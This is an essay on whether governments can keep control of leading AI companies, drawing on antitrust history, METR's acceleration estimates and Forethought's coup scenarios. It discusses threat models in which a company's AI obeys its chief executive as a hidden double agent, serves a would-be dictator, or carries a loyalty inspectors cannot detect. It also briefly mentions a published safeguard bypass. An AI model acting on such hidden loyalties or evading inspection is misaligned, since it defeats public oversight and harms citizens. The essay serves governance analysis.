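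Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the state's advantage might not last. Cotra expects governments to need AI to patch software, detect fraud and stop hostile drones, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI also speeds up AI research, one company's lead of a few months could grow until no other company's AI was good enough for these jobs. The police and the armed forces would then rely on that company's AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly expects that robot armies under AI command will eventually hold the real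 hard power, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The East India Company's soldiers were six months' sail from Parliament. In Cotra's scenario, the state's own army would be using the company's AI, so the number of weapons the state had would be a poor measure of its power over the company.

But for the scenario to come true, one company has to pull far ahead, the military has to adopt its AI for critical work, and the AI has to side with the company in a dispute. A government can refuse to depend on one supplier, though this gets harder if foreign armies are already using something better. New weapons would also require factories, materials and test sites, which are much harder to hide than software. The state's force therefore seems sufficient for now, and it will probably remain so as long as the government buys from several companies and knows what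 each is building.

### Replacement capacity

The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another in capability for years, and Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable". A government that breaks with one supplier can therefore turn to another. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Iran had no such choice in 1951, when the large oil companies all sided with Anglo-Iranian.

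However, the same lead in time means a bigger gap in ability when research speeds up. If AI makes both companies' research ten times faster, a rival three months behind lacks what used to be 30 months of progress. A substitute that was once good enough might then be useless against the leader.

Taking over the leading company might not help either. According to jhallard, labs have no reliable recipe for a frontier model, and a handful of researchers can determine whether a lab leads or falls behind. Much of what they know has never been written down, so the government cannot seize it. Many of these researchers are already rich, and California law lets them leave for a competitor. Meta hired stars from other labs for tens of millions of dollars each and still did not catch up. jhallard imagines a scenario in which the government forces a lab to retrain its model, a few key people quit, investors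 and customers lose confidence, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

American firms needed years to benefit from the German patents confiscated during the First World War because they lacked the people who knew the processes, which supports this argument.

The events of 2026 fit jhallard's argument less well. The Pentagon threatened and blacklisted Anthropic in February and March, and the export order followed in June. Yet METR found Anthropic's progress faster in October than before, and the company later held what Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a blockbuster public offering. Threats alone did not wreck the company, but the government never forced it to retrain a model, so the harshest step in jhallard's scenario remains untested.

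The essay also contains a good argument against its main point. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people can resist coercion because those people can leave. If it needs only 15 executives to supervise automated research, the government can deal with them much as it deals with the managers of a defense contractor. At a company with superhuman AI, much of the valuable knowledge might be in the model. Seizing the model and the data centers would then give the state far more than seizing a chemical patent did, provided the model would work for its new owner. Automation could therefore make a company easier to take over, even as it made the company more dangerous to confront.

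### Allies and triggers

Public hostility to AI gives politicians a reason to act, and some pressure now comes from inside the companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter Import AI that about 1,337 employees of the main Western labs have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive. Theodore Vail of AT&T also welcomed regulation, which then protected his monopoly for decades, so it matters how the rules would affect smaller competitors. But AI researchers can tell Congress much more about their companies' plans than oil workers or telephone operators could have.

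Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that public opposition would remain effective. Hadshar argued in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to run a huge company or stage a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI could do all valuable work, a strike would not hurt a company's owners. Governments could collect revenue from the AI sector and would depend less on ordinary taxpayers, much as the rulers of some oil states do.

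Elections could continue without deciding much. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidates compete over who will give unemployed voters the most money. A small group of oligarchs meanwhile decides foreign policy and investment.

One objection is that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most of today's elite and the staff of every company that was not in the lead, so they would have strong reasons to unite against it. Hadshar replies that events might move too fast for them, or that a war or mass unemployment might distract them. Rising returns on their investments could also satisfy many rich people who might otherwise resist. These replies show only that opposition could fail. Hadshar adds that extreme concentration of power would not be much of a concern if AI stayed at its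 current level. The Mexican oil workers who started the 1938 takeover had leverage because the companies needed them, and most workers still have that leverage.

Triggers might become rarer too, because decisions passing gradually to AI systems would be harder to notice than a bank failure or an army mutiny, and people might mistake the change for ordinary corruption. But the June export order shows that a government can act on very little. Somebody published a claimed method of bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards on June 10, and the order came two days later. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed found only minor software flaws that were already known.

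### Speed

Suppose AI multiplies the speed of a company's research by s, and a state takes T months to respond. During that time the company makes

P = s × T

P is measured in months of progress at the company's old pace. The table applies the formula to three responses.

| State response | T | P if s = 2 | P if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil suit, from complaint to Supreme Court ruling | 54 months | 9 years | 45 years |
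| Bell suit, from complaint to approved settlement | 93 months | 15.5 years | 77.5 years |
| Export order, from the launch of Claude Fable 5 to its shutdown | 3 days | 6 days | 30 days |

By the same formula, officials have 12 ÷ s months to act before the company makes a year's worth of ordinary progress. That is six months if s is 2, but only about five weeks if s is 10. Even the Supreme Court's unusually quick ruling on the steel mills came about eight weeks after Truman's order.

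A lawsuit like the one against Standard Oil would be far too slow at these speeds. The export order was fast enough, but it switched off only two models. A government could use such orders to gain time for a slower measure, but only if they also covered the company's internal work.

New laws may also come too late. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favors starting with transparency laws and using the evidence they produce to write stronger rules. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, in Transformer, objects that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves little time for legislating in stages.

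The best current estimate for a real company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right and progress has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1, so s is about 1.8.

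The estimate covers gains on tasks with clear answers, so it does not measure how well a model can judge a situation or outmaneuver a government. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes separate tests on tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a campaign against regulators is probably more like these tasks than like coding.

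Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa of METR has modeled what happens when other work holds researchers back. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only double their speed.

But s could also rise during a dispute, which would make the table's figures too low. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Governments can use AI too, and if it made a state's response twice as fast, P would halve. AI would help most with reading documents and drafting orders. Witnesses, defendants and voters would still need time, and a court that rushed them would make its decisions less legitimate.

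### A company or the government in control?

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first organization to build it could come to dominate the world. It concludes that a private company is less likely to do so than a government project. The company's government starts with far more military power than the company and can monitor it. Once the company is clearly becoming too powerful, the government can take it over or threaten to. Nobody has such authority over a government project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

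This matches most of the historical cases, but it depends on officials noticing in time. METR's staff needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's permission to learn that the company had roughly doubled its pace.

If one AI project might come to dominate, Forethought would prefer that governments lead it, ideally a coalition of democracies. Corporate boards weren't designed to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought also expects the government to step in eventually, and a rushed takeover of the project would probably leave out other countries. It presents these conclusions as tentative.

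Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the opposite danger, a government that takes control of the AI and then escapes every check on its own power. Even dictators need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, but a head of state could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person. Jackson had to replace two Treasury secretaries before he found one who would remove the government's deposits from the Second Bank, whereas an AI system built to obey him would have done it the same day. A small group of officials with exclusive use of the best AI could also use it to plan political strategy, spread propaganda and find weak points in the constitution.

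Forethought therefore advises governments not to centralize AI development unless centralizing is necessary to reduce other risks. Its two papers are consistent, because one is about who should lead if a single project is going to dominate, and the other is about preventing anyone from dominating.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also rate the danger of a permanent bad regime higher under a US national project than under lightly regulated private companies, but they rate the danger of misuse by others much lower, because fewer people would have access to the technology. These ratings are their own judgments. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers either path unacceptably dangerous and wants the world to be able to halt AI development.

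It seems better to keep a state takeover of the company possible but limit in advance what officials could do with the AI. When Russia took Yukos, the power passed to a president whom no independent court or parliament could restrain. A government that had taken over superhuman AI would be harder to restrain than one that had taken over an oil company.

### Outside access and obedience to the law

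Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model that they use internally. The police, the courts, journalists and rival companies would then have AI as good as the leading company's. This would prevent a company from hiding its lead but also put dangerous abilities on the market. A strict rule might have forced Anthropic and OpenAI to sell the unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography. Forethought's version is to share advanced models with several independent groups, which avoids much of this danger, but somebody has to choose the groups.

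Access to the same model also does not give everyone the same power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who puts the computing power that AI companies use to run their models at something like 10,000 times what outsiders use. The figure is rhetorical, but a government agency with one copy of a model could hardly match a company running a million. The state would need its own data centers or a guaranteed share of someone else's.

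Cotra's second proposal is to require companies to train AI to obey the law instead of its owner, and to have internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Such an AI would refuse an order from a company or a president to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer might.

But the law is often unclear, and some harmful orders are legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military AI is told to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which comes first. An AI that followed only the law would also have allowed the lawful uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Obedience to the law therefore protects the public only as well as the law does, and whoever controls the legislature can change the law.

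### Independent verification

Both of Cotra's proposals need an outsider to check that companies comply. METR's work on Anthropic shows that outsiders can find what a company's own reports leave out. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded this factor. METR read both versions and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

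All this depended on Anthropic's consent, and a company that wanted to hide something could refuse such a review. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, though METR could disclose the removal. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it (METR 2026).

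Governments have had stronger arrangements before, as when the Bureau of Corporations investigated Standard Oil and published its findings without giving the company a veto. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report and anything else Anthropic knows about its acceleration. That would be a good start, but subpoenaed records cover only what was known at the time, and a company's models can change within weeks. Verification needs permanent access for inspectors who understand the technology. They should work in several separate teams so that one captured or mistaken inspector cannot mislead everyone. Forethought warns that even good inspectors might fail to detect a hidden loyalty if the company's AI were far ahead of their own tools. This is a strong reason to set up inspections before any company reaches that point.

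### Gradual control

A government could also extend its control gradually without ever seizing the company. In one version, which Jhallard calls "nationalization by patience", the state waits until automation has made the researchers less important, then uses board seats and regulation to manage the remaining executives. The researchers would have less reason to leave in protest, and the company would stay near the frontier. The export dispute ended with a small step of this kind. DW reports that the government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and fix security risks.

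Waiting has drawbacks when research is accelerating. Saudi Arabia took seven years to buy Aramco. In that time, an AI company would make 14 years of ordinary progress at s = 2 and 70 years at s = 10. Waiting for the researchers to lose their leverage also means waiting until fewer people inside the company can refuse a bad order from the chief executive or the government. Hadshar and Forethought fear this loss of leverage most, though it is also what makes gradual control easy.

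Congress could reduce the delay by deciding the steps in advance and tying each one to a company's test results. The government might station permanent inspectors at a company that reached one level of capability and gain the power to block its releases at the next. Even while objecting to the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. This schedule would avoid a new political fight at every step, but it would work only if the inspectors could tell which level a company had reached.
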